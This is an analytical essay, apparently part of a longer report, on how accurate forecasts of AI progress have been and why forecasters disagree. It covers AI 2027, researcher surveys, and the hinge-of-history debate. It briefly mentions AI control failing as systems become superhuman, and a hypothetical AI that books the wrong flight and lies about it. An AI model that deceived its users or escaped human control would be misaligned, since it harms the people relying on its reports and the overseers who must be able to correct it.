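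The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The participants therefore underestimated the pace of change in software but overestimated it in industrial plant.

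The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports. Individual participants did no better than a program that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favored these programs. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation.

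The Institute found essentially no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about the risks humanity faces by 2100, so the tournament gives little basis for deciding whose view of the distant future to trust.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story of the next five years that he tried to make as realistic as possible. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) applies Arb's grading scheme to 35 predictions from the story's account of 2022 to 2024. The grader judged 19 totally correct, nine ambiguous or partly correct, and seven wrong. Accuracy fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024.

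Some of Kokotajlo's correct predictions were hard to make. He predicted that AI revenue in 2023 would be high enough to repay the cost of training within about a year. He also predicted that developers would stop relying on ever larger models and let models work for longer before answering, as today's reasoning models and agents do. The grader's impression was that he did better on technical claims than on social ones and was, if anything, too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

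Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed" on propaganda. He had expected political groups to use AI for censorship and persuasion so heavily that the internet would split into separate ideological territories, including one built by a Mormon coalition. He had also expected new factories to relieve the chip shortage in 2024, but the shortage got worse. He rejects the idea that he generally overestimates how fast AI spreads, however. He had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and more than a billion people now use AI. He had also predicted that AI would not yet have raised GDP.

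This record deserves respect, but it would deserve more if someone had chosen Kokotajlo's essay for grading before the outcomes were known. People grade it because it turned out well, and nobody has checked all the other AI scenarios from 2021. One person did the grading in about an hour, relying mostly on intuition.

*AI 2027* avoids the first problem, since it was famous before anyone could know how it would turn out. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, estimated that AI had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace on measurable quantities, so a year of real time covered about eight months of the scenario. The figure depends on how the predictions are weighted, since seven of the 15 measurable ones concerned computing power, and counting all 15 equally would raise the mean to 75%.

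The details vary a good deal:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.
- The leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June.
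- AI had sped up AI research much less than predicted. The team's estimate for the end of 2025 was close to what it had originally assumed for the story's beginning.

The last of these matters most because everything dramatic in *AI 2027* follows from AI speeding up its own development. A scenario can therefore be nearly right about revenue and chips and still be wrong about what comes next.

By August 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. This does not necessarily mean that AI progress had sped up, because the team had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Its largest error was on public concern about AI, which had risen far less than predicted, according to the survey the team had chosen. The events of the chapter "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government brings the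 country's AI projects together and prioritizes computing power, had not happened either.

Outside forecasters at FutureSearch studied the timeline models in 2025 and concluded that superhuman programmers would take longer to arrive than the models predicted, because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. The scenario seemed far-fetched to them at the time, but a year later one of them wrote that many of its specific predictions were "scarily close" to reality.

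### Too slow on AI, too fast on society?

These results suggest that people underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how quickly society will change. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* offers a good test of this, because the 421 people surveyed gave numbers for both. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

The respondents were almost exactly right about two of five benchmarks for the end of 2025, one in machine-learning research and one in very hard mathematics. Their forecasts were too low on two others. They predicted 62% on a cybersecurity test where the best system reached 82%, and 60% on a computer-use test where the best system reached 72.6%. Like *AI 2027*, they predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified. Respondents with shorter timelines did no better than the others.

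The forecasts about society erred in both directions. The forecasters predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They also predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains some of the revenue error. Had they started from the true figure of about $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue would triple, they would still have predicted only $19 billion.

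Some enthusiasts have underestimated AI revenue, but Leopold Aschenbrenner overestimated it in 2024, when he forecast $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leo do* calls this his clearest miss, since the best figure a few months before the deadline was $60 billion.

| Forecast | What AI can do | The wider world |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for dates up to 2019 | Mostly too fast, but right about chess | Too fast on life expectancy and virtual reality |
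| The 2022 tournament | Much too slow | Too fast on climate technology |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Slightly too slow | Too fast on propaganda and chip factories, too slow on the number of users |
| *AI 2027* | Somewhat too fast | Close on revenue in 2025, too fast on public concern and Chinese policy |
| The 2025 survey | Close, or slightly too slow | Too slow on revenue, too fast on public concern |

The pattern holds only in part. Forecasters from many fields badly underestimated AI in 2022, but Kurzweil and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. In the right-hand column, forecasters expected governments and the public to react sooner than they did, and industry to build things faster than it did. They often underestimated how many people would use AI and how much they would pay for it. The first of these results gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect institutions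 to adapt slowly, but the revenue figures fit less well with their doubts about how deeply people use AI.

Arb's data support a more modest version of the pattern, that society is harder to predict than technology. Asimov was right on 73% of his purely technological predictions and 32% of those that also involved the economy or culture. For Clarke the figures were 51% and 40%, and for Heinlein 41% and 19%, again leaving out ambiguous cases. These figures don't show whether the wrong predictions were too fast or too slow.

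All of this evidence is thin. Four of the table's five rows cover the same few years, when language models improved faster than most people had expected, so a single surprise could explain much of what those rows have in common. The forecasters and graders also overlap. Kokotajlo wrote one of the scenarios and led the team that wrote the other. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, commented on the grading of the 2021 essay, and his organisation collaborated on the analysis of the survey. Almost nobody has graded forecasts by people who expected AI to disappoint, partly because few of them gave dates.

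The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029, and Vinge's outer limit is the end of 2030.

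## What do forecasters expect now, and why do they disagree?

Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 is no longer unusual. Central forecasts for AI that can do most or all human work now range from the late 2020s to 2116, but the forecasters answered at different times and had different kinds of AI in mind.

### Two dates from one survey

The largest survey of AI researchers took place in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), collected forecasts from 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 estimated when the same would be true of every occupation. Grace and colleagues averaged the answers to each question into one probability curve, which reaches 50%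 in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were about feasibility, with instructions to ignore adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the think tank RAND, wrongly describes the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Language models drafted most of the review, and RAND's researchers missed this error when they checked it.

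Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. The second difference seems the more likely cause. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may give a date for that job, while someone who reads "every task" may answer from a general impression of how fast AI is moving. This explanation is only a guess, but the gap itself is unlikely to be chance, since it was 75 years in a similar survey in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

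Wording also affected the answers in another way. Half the respondents gave a probability for each of several years, and the other half gave a year for each of several probabilities. On the question about tasks, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first group's answers and 17 years away in the second group's. Many researchers evidently have no settled date in mind, so "experts expect human-level AI in 2047" makes the result sound much firmer than it is.

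The change between surveys may be more informative than either date. The year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks moved only from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022, then fell to 2047 in 2023. Even the 2023 forecasts are now old. Respondents that year thought 33 of 39 specific tasks would more likely than not be feasible within ten years. The six exceptions included solving a Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, but AI solved one of these problems three years later.

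### A panel from the spring of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent survey, held between 20 April and 11 May. Its milestone is a commercial AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. This is easier than either of the 2023 milestones, since it leaves out physical work and allows the AI to be more expensive than a person. Panel members forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

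Both dates assume that it happens before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by about 2057.

The experts also rated how much AI would matter by 2040, and on average gave a 35% chance to the two highest levels of the scale, which include events such as agriculture and the rise of the human species. Yet their other answers imply only about a 20% chance of the AGI milestone by 2039. Perhaps they think AI could change the world as much as farming did while professionals still outperform it in some office jobs. Or their answers may be inconsistent, as the researchers' answers were in 2023.

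Some evidence already suggests that the panel was too cautious about the near future. When the survey opened, the best AI had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. The survey also took place several months before the famous proofs of the autumn.

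### Moving dates

The *AI 2027* team publishes revised forecasts every few months. The table gives two members' medians, except in the last row, where the team says only that the milestone will likely arrive in 2027.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
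| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An automated coder is AI that a leading company would give up all its human programmers to keep. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Both are narrower than strong AGI, so forecasts in rows for different milestones aren't directly comparable.

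The scenario's title has caused confusion. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. If a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 13% in 2029 and 12% in 2030, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%. In January 2026, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* complained that the Guardian, the Washington Post and other newspapers had compared the old most likely year with new medians, which made the shift in the team's forecasts look bigger than it was.

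The team moved its dates earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, faster than the team had thought. By August, the team had added a second method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain over working unaided (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a speed-up of about 20 times. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder around May 2028. Starting from a speed-up of only 1.2 would delay this by about a year, so the forecast depends much more on whether the doubling continues than on how useful AI is today.

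It is also hard to measure how useful AI is today. AI Futures Project cites a survey in which Anthropic's employees reported an average fourfold speed-up, and a METR study that measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thought its figure was too low, because people who found AI very useful were less willing to take part. There is also good reason to distrust the employees' figure, because experienced programmers in an earlier METR trial, described in RAND's review, believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

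The latest revision was the largest. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. This implies that AI speeds up progress by about 1.7 times (2^0.8), which the team says is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now the whole team thinks it will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

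The update depends heavily on one estimate. METR would not be surprised if the overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If AI's share of the speed-up were still 80%, AI would have multiplied the pace by between 1.2 and 2.4, and at the low end most of the case for the update would disappear.

Several other forecasters have followed much the same pattern. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks 15 forecasts from individuals and groups. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Dario Amodei, the forecasting site Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved their forecasts later, and only one of the 15 moved earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The post's author feels able to guess the direction of the next update, and notes that a forecaster who can do this should update now. The shared swings also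 suggest that these forecasters are reacting to the same few pieces of news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 15 independent judgements would be.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel publicly changed his forecast in 2026. Earlier that year he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", published on 13 November, he predicted that AI would equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

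Two weeks later, Ege Erdil, who has written on explosive growth, was more cautious than Patel in a debate that Patel published as "AI researchers debate what we should do next". Erdil gave roughly a one-in-five chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than every human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. That is still ten years earlier than the median expert's date for an easier milestone.

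| Who | When | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* team | November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's AI researchers | 2027 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI better than most professionals at non-physical work | 2047 |
| Experts on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 |
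| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better at every occupation | 2116 |

Only the last date in the table fits the slow-paced view that radical change is a century or more away. Most of the people listed expect human-level AI within the next few decades but disagree about which decade. Slow-paced futurists who accept these earlier dates have to argue that society will change slowly anyway.

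### Three separate disputes

RAND's review sorts the disagreement into disputes about capability, takeoff and diffusion. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because one is forecasting capability and the other diffusion.

The dispute about capability is over whether AI companies can reach AGI by training systems like today's with more data and computing power. So far, extra computing power has improved these systems steadily across several orders of magnitude. Critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun reply that language models have no proper model of the world and cannot plan. Companies may also use up the supply of good human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Some sceptics also argue that present systems can't invent the methods that would have to replace them. The proofs of 2026 weaken this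 claim, since specialists found completely new constructions in at least one of them, though a new proof is easier to check than a new way of building AI.

Both sides expect benchmark scores to rise, so higher scores won't settle this dispute. Epoch AI notes that people can expect scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines if they doubt that the scores are a good guide to real work. It sees this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company that Erdil co-founded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends watching whether systems that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle unfamiliar problems and long chains of reasoning.

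The second dispute is whether takeoff would be fast or slow. A fast one might happen inside a company before outsiders noticed. The review also describes a still slower takeoff, in which a decade or more could pass between AI that automates all AI research and superintelligence because hardware, data or missing ideas would hold back progress. The researchers in the 2023 survey leaned towards a slower takeoff. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of matching them at every task, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

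AI could do a growing share of AI research without speeding it up, because companies may need ever more automated research just to maintain their present pace. METR's November estimate is better evidence in principle, since it concerns the pace itself. But the companies hold the most useful records and have little reason to share them.

RAND's researchers think the third dispute, about diffusion, may be the hardest to settle gradually, because early productivity figures are consistent with either a fast or a slow transformation. We may not learn how much the obstacles slow diffusion until AI is much more capable.

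Clearer definitions would remove only some of these disagreements. The review describes people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, who reach very different conclusions. It also reports a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a question with hardly any ambiguity. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or higher, and another quarter at about 30% or lower. AI solved one of the problems 14 years before the deadline.

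### Opponents in the same room

Long discussions have done little to bring the two sides together. The Forecasting Research Institute says its 2022 tournament rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of taking part, according to RAND's review. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) mentions another project in which small groups of opposed experts worked together for months, again with little convergence.

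Koçak and her colleagues tried to find the sources of disagreement by using language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast into definitions, present facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, and values. Opponents on extinction and on jobs differed mostly in their forecasts and causal beliefs. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do now and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The study is about risk rather than dates, so it supports RAND's account only indirectly.

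Koçak and colleagues also found that opponents rarely disagree about present facts, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2025 guide that the two camps can't agree even on things anyone could observe, such as how fast AI is spreading. Conflicting estimates of how much AI helps programmers suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor are right. Koçak and colleagues may have missed such differences because podcast guests don't talk in enough detail to reveal them. If the camps do disagree about present facts, better measurement could settle part of the argument long before the forecasts come due.

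### The joint statement

In July 2025, several of the people involved met at a two-day workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a statement with Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

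They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrived. As AI took over some tasks, people would move to others, and the tasks AI still couldn't do would limit the pace of research. They thought that by 2027 or 2028 a single system might outscore the best humans on nearly every benchmark then in use. Yet none of them would have been very surprised if AI in late 2029 still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. By reliably, they meant as dependably as a human travel agent, who might choose an inconvenient flight but would not book one to London and lie about it.

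They also agreed that AI companies should have to disclose their safety measures, admit independent auditors and protect whistleblowers, and that governments should build their own expertise and watch for an intelligence explosion happening in secret. They opposed giving today's AI control of critical systems, because no one has solved alignment, the problem of making AI act according to human values and intentions.

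Forecasters disagree first about what strong AGI is. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as a property of a system together with its surroundings, so they doubt that anyone could build it in a laboratory. They think developers would have to learn from real-world use, which would limit their speed. The *AI 2027* team sees today's systems as early signs of strong AGI. The team thought mistakes like those AI systems make when booking flights would probably disappear within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected them to last much longer.

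The two sides disagree about safety for similar reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI by other means even if alignment remains unsolved. *AI 2027* argues that those means will fail as AI becomes more superhuman. It also allows that people might one day hand important decisions to AI, if someone has rigorously shown that the AI is safe.

The statement's boldest shared forecast was that in early 2029 the world would probably look much as it did in 2025, people would still do most jobs, and AI would not be able to "independently discover new science". The *AI 2027* authors said they agreed "only barely", because their median forecasts for strong AGI were between 2030 and 2035.

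Within a year, results in mathematics cast doubt on this forecast. OpenAI released its proofs 11 months after the statement, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed a month later. Whether they refute the forecast depends on the meaning of "independently" and "science", which the statement did not define. The proofs may not count, because people chose the problems and mathematics needs no laboratory. An AI that chose its own question in biology, designed the experiments and recognised an important result would refute the forecast more clearly. The two AI-written papers that reviewers rejected suggest that the models behind them were far from able to do this.

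Even so, a reader who relied on the statement in 2025 would have been badly unprepared for the autumn of 2026. This part fairly counts as a miss for both sides. The forecast about jobs has held up so far. But the two sides no longer agree, because people who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 can hardly still expect a familiar world in early 2029.

### What should change a reader's mind?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide to AI as Normal Technology that neither disappointments nor breakthroughs in AI should make readers switch between the two views, because they expect society to change slowly even if AI keeps improving quickly. They question how good someone's evidence was if a single product release changed their mind. They also doubt that a compromise makes sense, because each view is a connected account of how technology affects society, and they say that if theirs is wrong,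 it is probably wrong as a whole.

This claim is too strong, because evidence should move a reader whenever it was more likely on one view than on the other. Suppose a reader starts out thinking the two views equally likely, and gives a burst of famous proofs in 2026 a 20% chance on the *AI 2027* view and a 10% chance on the other. After seeing the proofs, the reader should give the *AI 2027* view a probability of about 67%. Narayanan and Kapoor are right only if the proofs were equally surprising on both views. They probably weren't, since *AI 2027* had come much closer to predicting AI of this kind by then.

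The same reasoning limits how much the proofs should change anyone's forecast. They are direct evidence about capability, and Patel had doubted how soon AI would become so capable, so it was reasonable for him to change his dates a great deal. They are much weaker evidence about how long hospitals or courts will take to change.

Evidence about AI self-improvement matters more. The *AI 2027* forecast depends on self-improvement, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't consider it central to the dispute, concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it. If outsiders with access to company records confirmed that AI was doubling the pace of AI progress, that would be evidence for a fast takeoff. Little change in pace after AI took over most of the research would suggest that other bottlenecks matter more.

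Narayanan and Kapoor also make two predictions about AI that people could test fairly soon. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI clearly did better at either, that would count against their belief that few real-world tasks leave much room to improve on human performance.

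For diffusion, they plan to track when AI agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They say such capability is necessary but not always sufficient for large effects, and accept that it will be a much harder test of their claims about outside barriers than today's AI is.

The *AI 2027* team's forecast can be checked sooner. If AI companies still depend on their human researchers at the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the team will have been wrong about a date that all its forecasters thought likely.

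## Is it suspicious to think that our own time is decisive?

Forecasts of superintelligence within a few years often come with the larger claim that people alive today will determine how the rest of history goes. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". This sounds like too great a coincidence to many people. Millions of centuries may lie ahead, and very few centuries can be the most influential, so the claim that ours is one of them needs strong evidence.

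Bayes' rule lets us calculate how strong the evidence must be. Suppose the claim that our time is decisive has a prior probability, meaning its probability before anyone looks at the evidence, of 1 in 1,000. That is odds of 1 to 999. To raise the probability to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the evidence has to multiply the odds by 999/9, or 111. This means we must be 111 times as likely to see the evidence if the claim is true as if it is false.

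### MacAskill's long odds

MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, starts from a much lower prior. He measures how influential a time is by the expected good from spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it, so people who live at a turning point without knowing it, or who can do nothing about it, don't count. He then treats us as a random sample of everyone who will ever live. If humanity settles a thousandth of the galaxy's stars, each with a billion people a century for a billion years, a trillion trillion people are still to come. The chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as dealing three royal flushes in a row. With only 100 trillion people to come, it is 1 in 100 million, and the evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 11 million to reach 10%. MacAskill says that a randomised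 trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance multiplies the odds by about 3.

Very unlikely things do happen. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, and we still believe it when we see it. But if the cards came out in perfect order, we would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the belief that we live at the hinge of history is "fishy" in the same way, because faulty reasoning could easily produce it.

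MacAskill tried to estimate how much such evidence should raise the odds that our time is decisive in an earlier forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). Suppose that people in only one of the past hundred centuries would have had seemingly strong evidence that they were living at the most influential time. Misleading evidence of this kind then appears in about 1% of centuries, so ours can multiply the odds by at most about 100. That would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 only to 1 in 1,000. MacAskill acknowledges that assuming only one such century is generous. His examples include the birth of Christianity, the time of Muhammad, the Reformation, the start of the Industrial Revolution and the world wars, which fall in five different centuries. Counting all five would reduce the maximum multiplier to about 20.

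MacAskill's second argument extrapolates from the growth of knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and had no idea how long humanity might last, so they would have done better to pass resources on to us than to try to shape the distant future. Since knowledge is still growing, our descendants will probably be better placed than we are, which is a reason to save resources for them.

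MacAskill makes two large concessions. Civilisation is still small and confined to one planet, so one person's resources are an unusually large share of the total. The economy is also growing at a rate that can't last. He says that anyone who sees at least a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of very fast growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around ours. Spread evenly over those hundred centuries, that gives each one a 1 in 1,000 chance, which is 100,000 times his prior of 1 in 100 million. But he argues that although fast growth makes the next few thousand years look special, it doesn't make this century more likely to be the most influential than the ones that follow.

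Someone deciding whether to act now may also only need to compare our time with later times that could inherit our resources, perhaps the next thousand years, rather than with the whole future. If each of those ten centuries is equally likely to be the most influential, there is a 1 in 10 chance that it is ours. MacAskill accepts that this narrower claim is much more plausible, though he prefers to compare people rather than centuries, which lowers the probability.

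MacAskill's argument also applies to only some rapid-change futurists. The long odds count against Nick Bostrom's view that the goals of the first superintelligence might determine how humanity's descendants use everything within their reach, but not against a forecast of explosive growth, since a transformation as large as the Industrial Revolution could happen by 2050 and be one of several. MacAskill accepts this, writing that anyone who can't believe the hinge claim has to reject Bostrom's view too.

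By 2025 MacAskill was arguing, with Fin Moorhouse, that people should start preparing now for an intelligence explosion. This isn't necessarily a reversal, because in a 2019 post he put the chance that we live at the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%, and allowed that even 0.1% might justify spending significant resources on the possibility.

### Should early centuries start with a higher prior?

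The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments on MacAskill's post that the argument depended mostly on the choice of prior. Extinction can happen only once, and so can lock-in, in which values, institutions or power become fixed for a very long time. If such an event happens early, it can't also happen late, so its probability should be lower for more distant centuries.

To illustrate this, Ord used a rule from the mathematician Laplace. If something has not happened in *n* periods, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) in the next one. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a one-time event this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord then argued for counting people rather than years. By his estimate, about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to roughly 1 in 20. A slightly different version of the rule gives 1 in 40.

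| Claim | Prior | How many times over the evidence must favour it to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| We are among the million most influential of 100 trillion people (MacAskill) | 1 in 100 million | 11 million |
| This is the most influential century (MacAskill's 2019 post) | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 |
| A once-only event happens this century, counting centuries (Ord) | 1 in 2,000 | 222 |
| The same, counting people (Ord) | 1 in 20 | 2 |

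Ord is right that once-only events need a prior that declines over time, and MacAskill agreed that earlier generations deserve more weight. Ord's figures are much less secure. MacAskill pointed out that they depend on when the counting starts, which could be with the first mammals or with the Industrial Revolution. Laplace's rule also implies that a once-only event had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of not happening in the past 2,000 centuries, which makes the history it starts from very unlikely. Ord's prior is also for the event happening, whereas MacAskill is asking whether we are the people best placed to affect it. If lock-in were certain this century but nobody could influence it, Ord's event would happen and we still wouldn't be influential in MacAskill's sense.

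Ord later said his main point was only that the prior should decline. He accepted that this weaker point establishes neither his own conclusion nor MacAskill's.

### Mogensen's correction

A stranger problem with MacAskill's definition is that it assumes humanity will survive and settle the stars, so anyone who knew his version of the claim to be true could stop worrying about extinction. For Parfit, as Mogensen (2022) points out in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, the hinge is a time when humanity might not survive.

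One can repair the definition by saying only that the *expected* number of future people is enormous, but then the lowest priors no longer follow. Let *N* be the number of people to come, in millions. The chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/*N* across all possible futures. This can be vastly larger than 1 divided by the average of *N*, because short futures contribute most to the average of 1/*N*, while long futures contribute most to the average of *N*. Mogensen gives the example of a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. The prior is then at least a tenth of 1 in 7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is some 13 trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure.

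Most of the remaining improbability comes from comparing one person with 7.7 billion contemporaries. If we rank generations instead of people, a 10% chance that ours is the last implies at least a 10% chance that it is the most influential from now on, since no others would follow.

The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on the 10% figure. For someone who puts the risk of near-term extinction at one in a million, the correction makes almost no difference. We therefore can't use a prior of this kind to judge whether the danger is high, because we have to estimate the danger before we can calculate the prior.

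Mogensen also doubts the argument from the trend since 1600. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment but seems to count spreading lasting values as direct spending, and it is hard to see why he treats them differently. Also, if the good people can do by investing has risen as fast as the good they can do by spending, the trend is no reason to wait.

### Is any other view less strange?

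Karnofsky says he doubted these arguments for years, probably mainly because it seemed absurd to be living at such a special time. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he argues that the alternatives are just as strange. Even if people take 500 years, or 100,000, to start spreading through the galaxy, we are still among the first of an astronomical number of people. Avoiding this conclusion requires confidence that people will never spread through the galaxy. He thinks there is more than a 50% chance that they won't, for various reasons, but finds it hard to see how anyone could be nearly certain. He would change his mind if astronomers found signs of intelligent life elsewhere, since whatever had kept other species from spreading would probably stop us too.

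This is a good reply to people who reject rapid change merely because it would make our time special. But it assumes that settling the galaxy is a realistic prospect, and it doesn't help much in judging when the change will come. Karnofsky observes that on a timeline of the galaxy, the gap between this century and 100,000 years from now is less than a pixel wide. Slow-paced and rapid-change futurists disagree about dates within that gap. He concedes that the longer wait lacks "the same urgency for our generation in particular".

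Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, takes up the burden of proof directly. He gives a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in one sense or another. The lower figure roughly follows from three estimates:

- a two-thirds chance that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress arrives by 2100
- at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them then soon stop being the main force in world events
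- at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable civilisation across the galaxy.

Multiplying the three gives 17%. As a prior, he supposes a 10% chance that such a civilisation begins within the next 10,000 years, or 1 in 1,000 per century. He says this leaves his estimate about 100 times too high, which slightly understates the gap. Raising the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 15% requires evidence that multiplies the odds by 176, and raising it to 30% requires evidence that multiplies them by 428.

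The history of AI closes part of this gap. A report from Open Philanthropy estimated what someone would predict if they knew only how long people had been trying to build AGI, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not yet succeeded. If the attempt began in 1956, the effort over the next few decades will be large relative to all the effort so far, so success in that time would not be very surprising. The report's best guesses, made in 2021, put the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 8 would raise that 20% to two-thirds.

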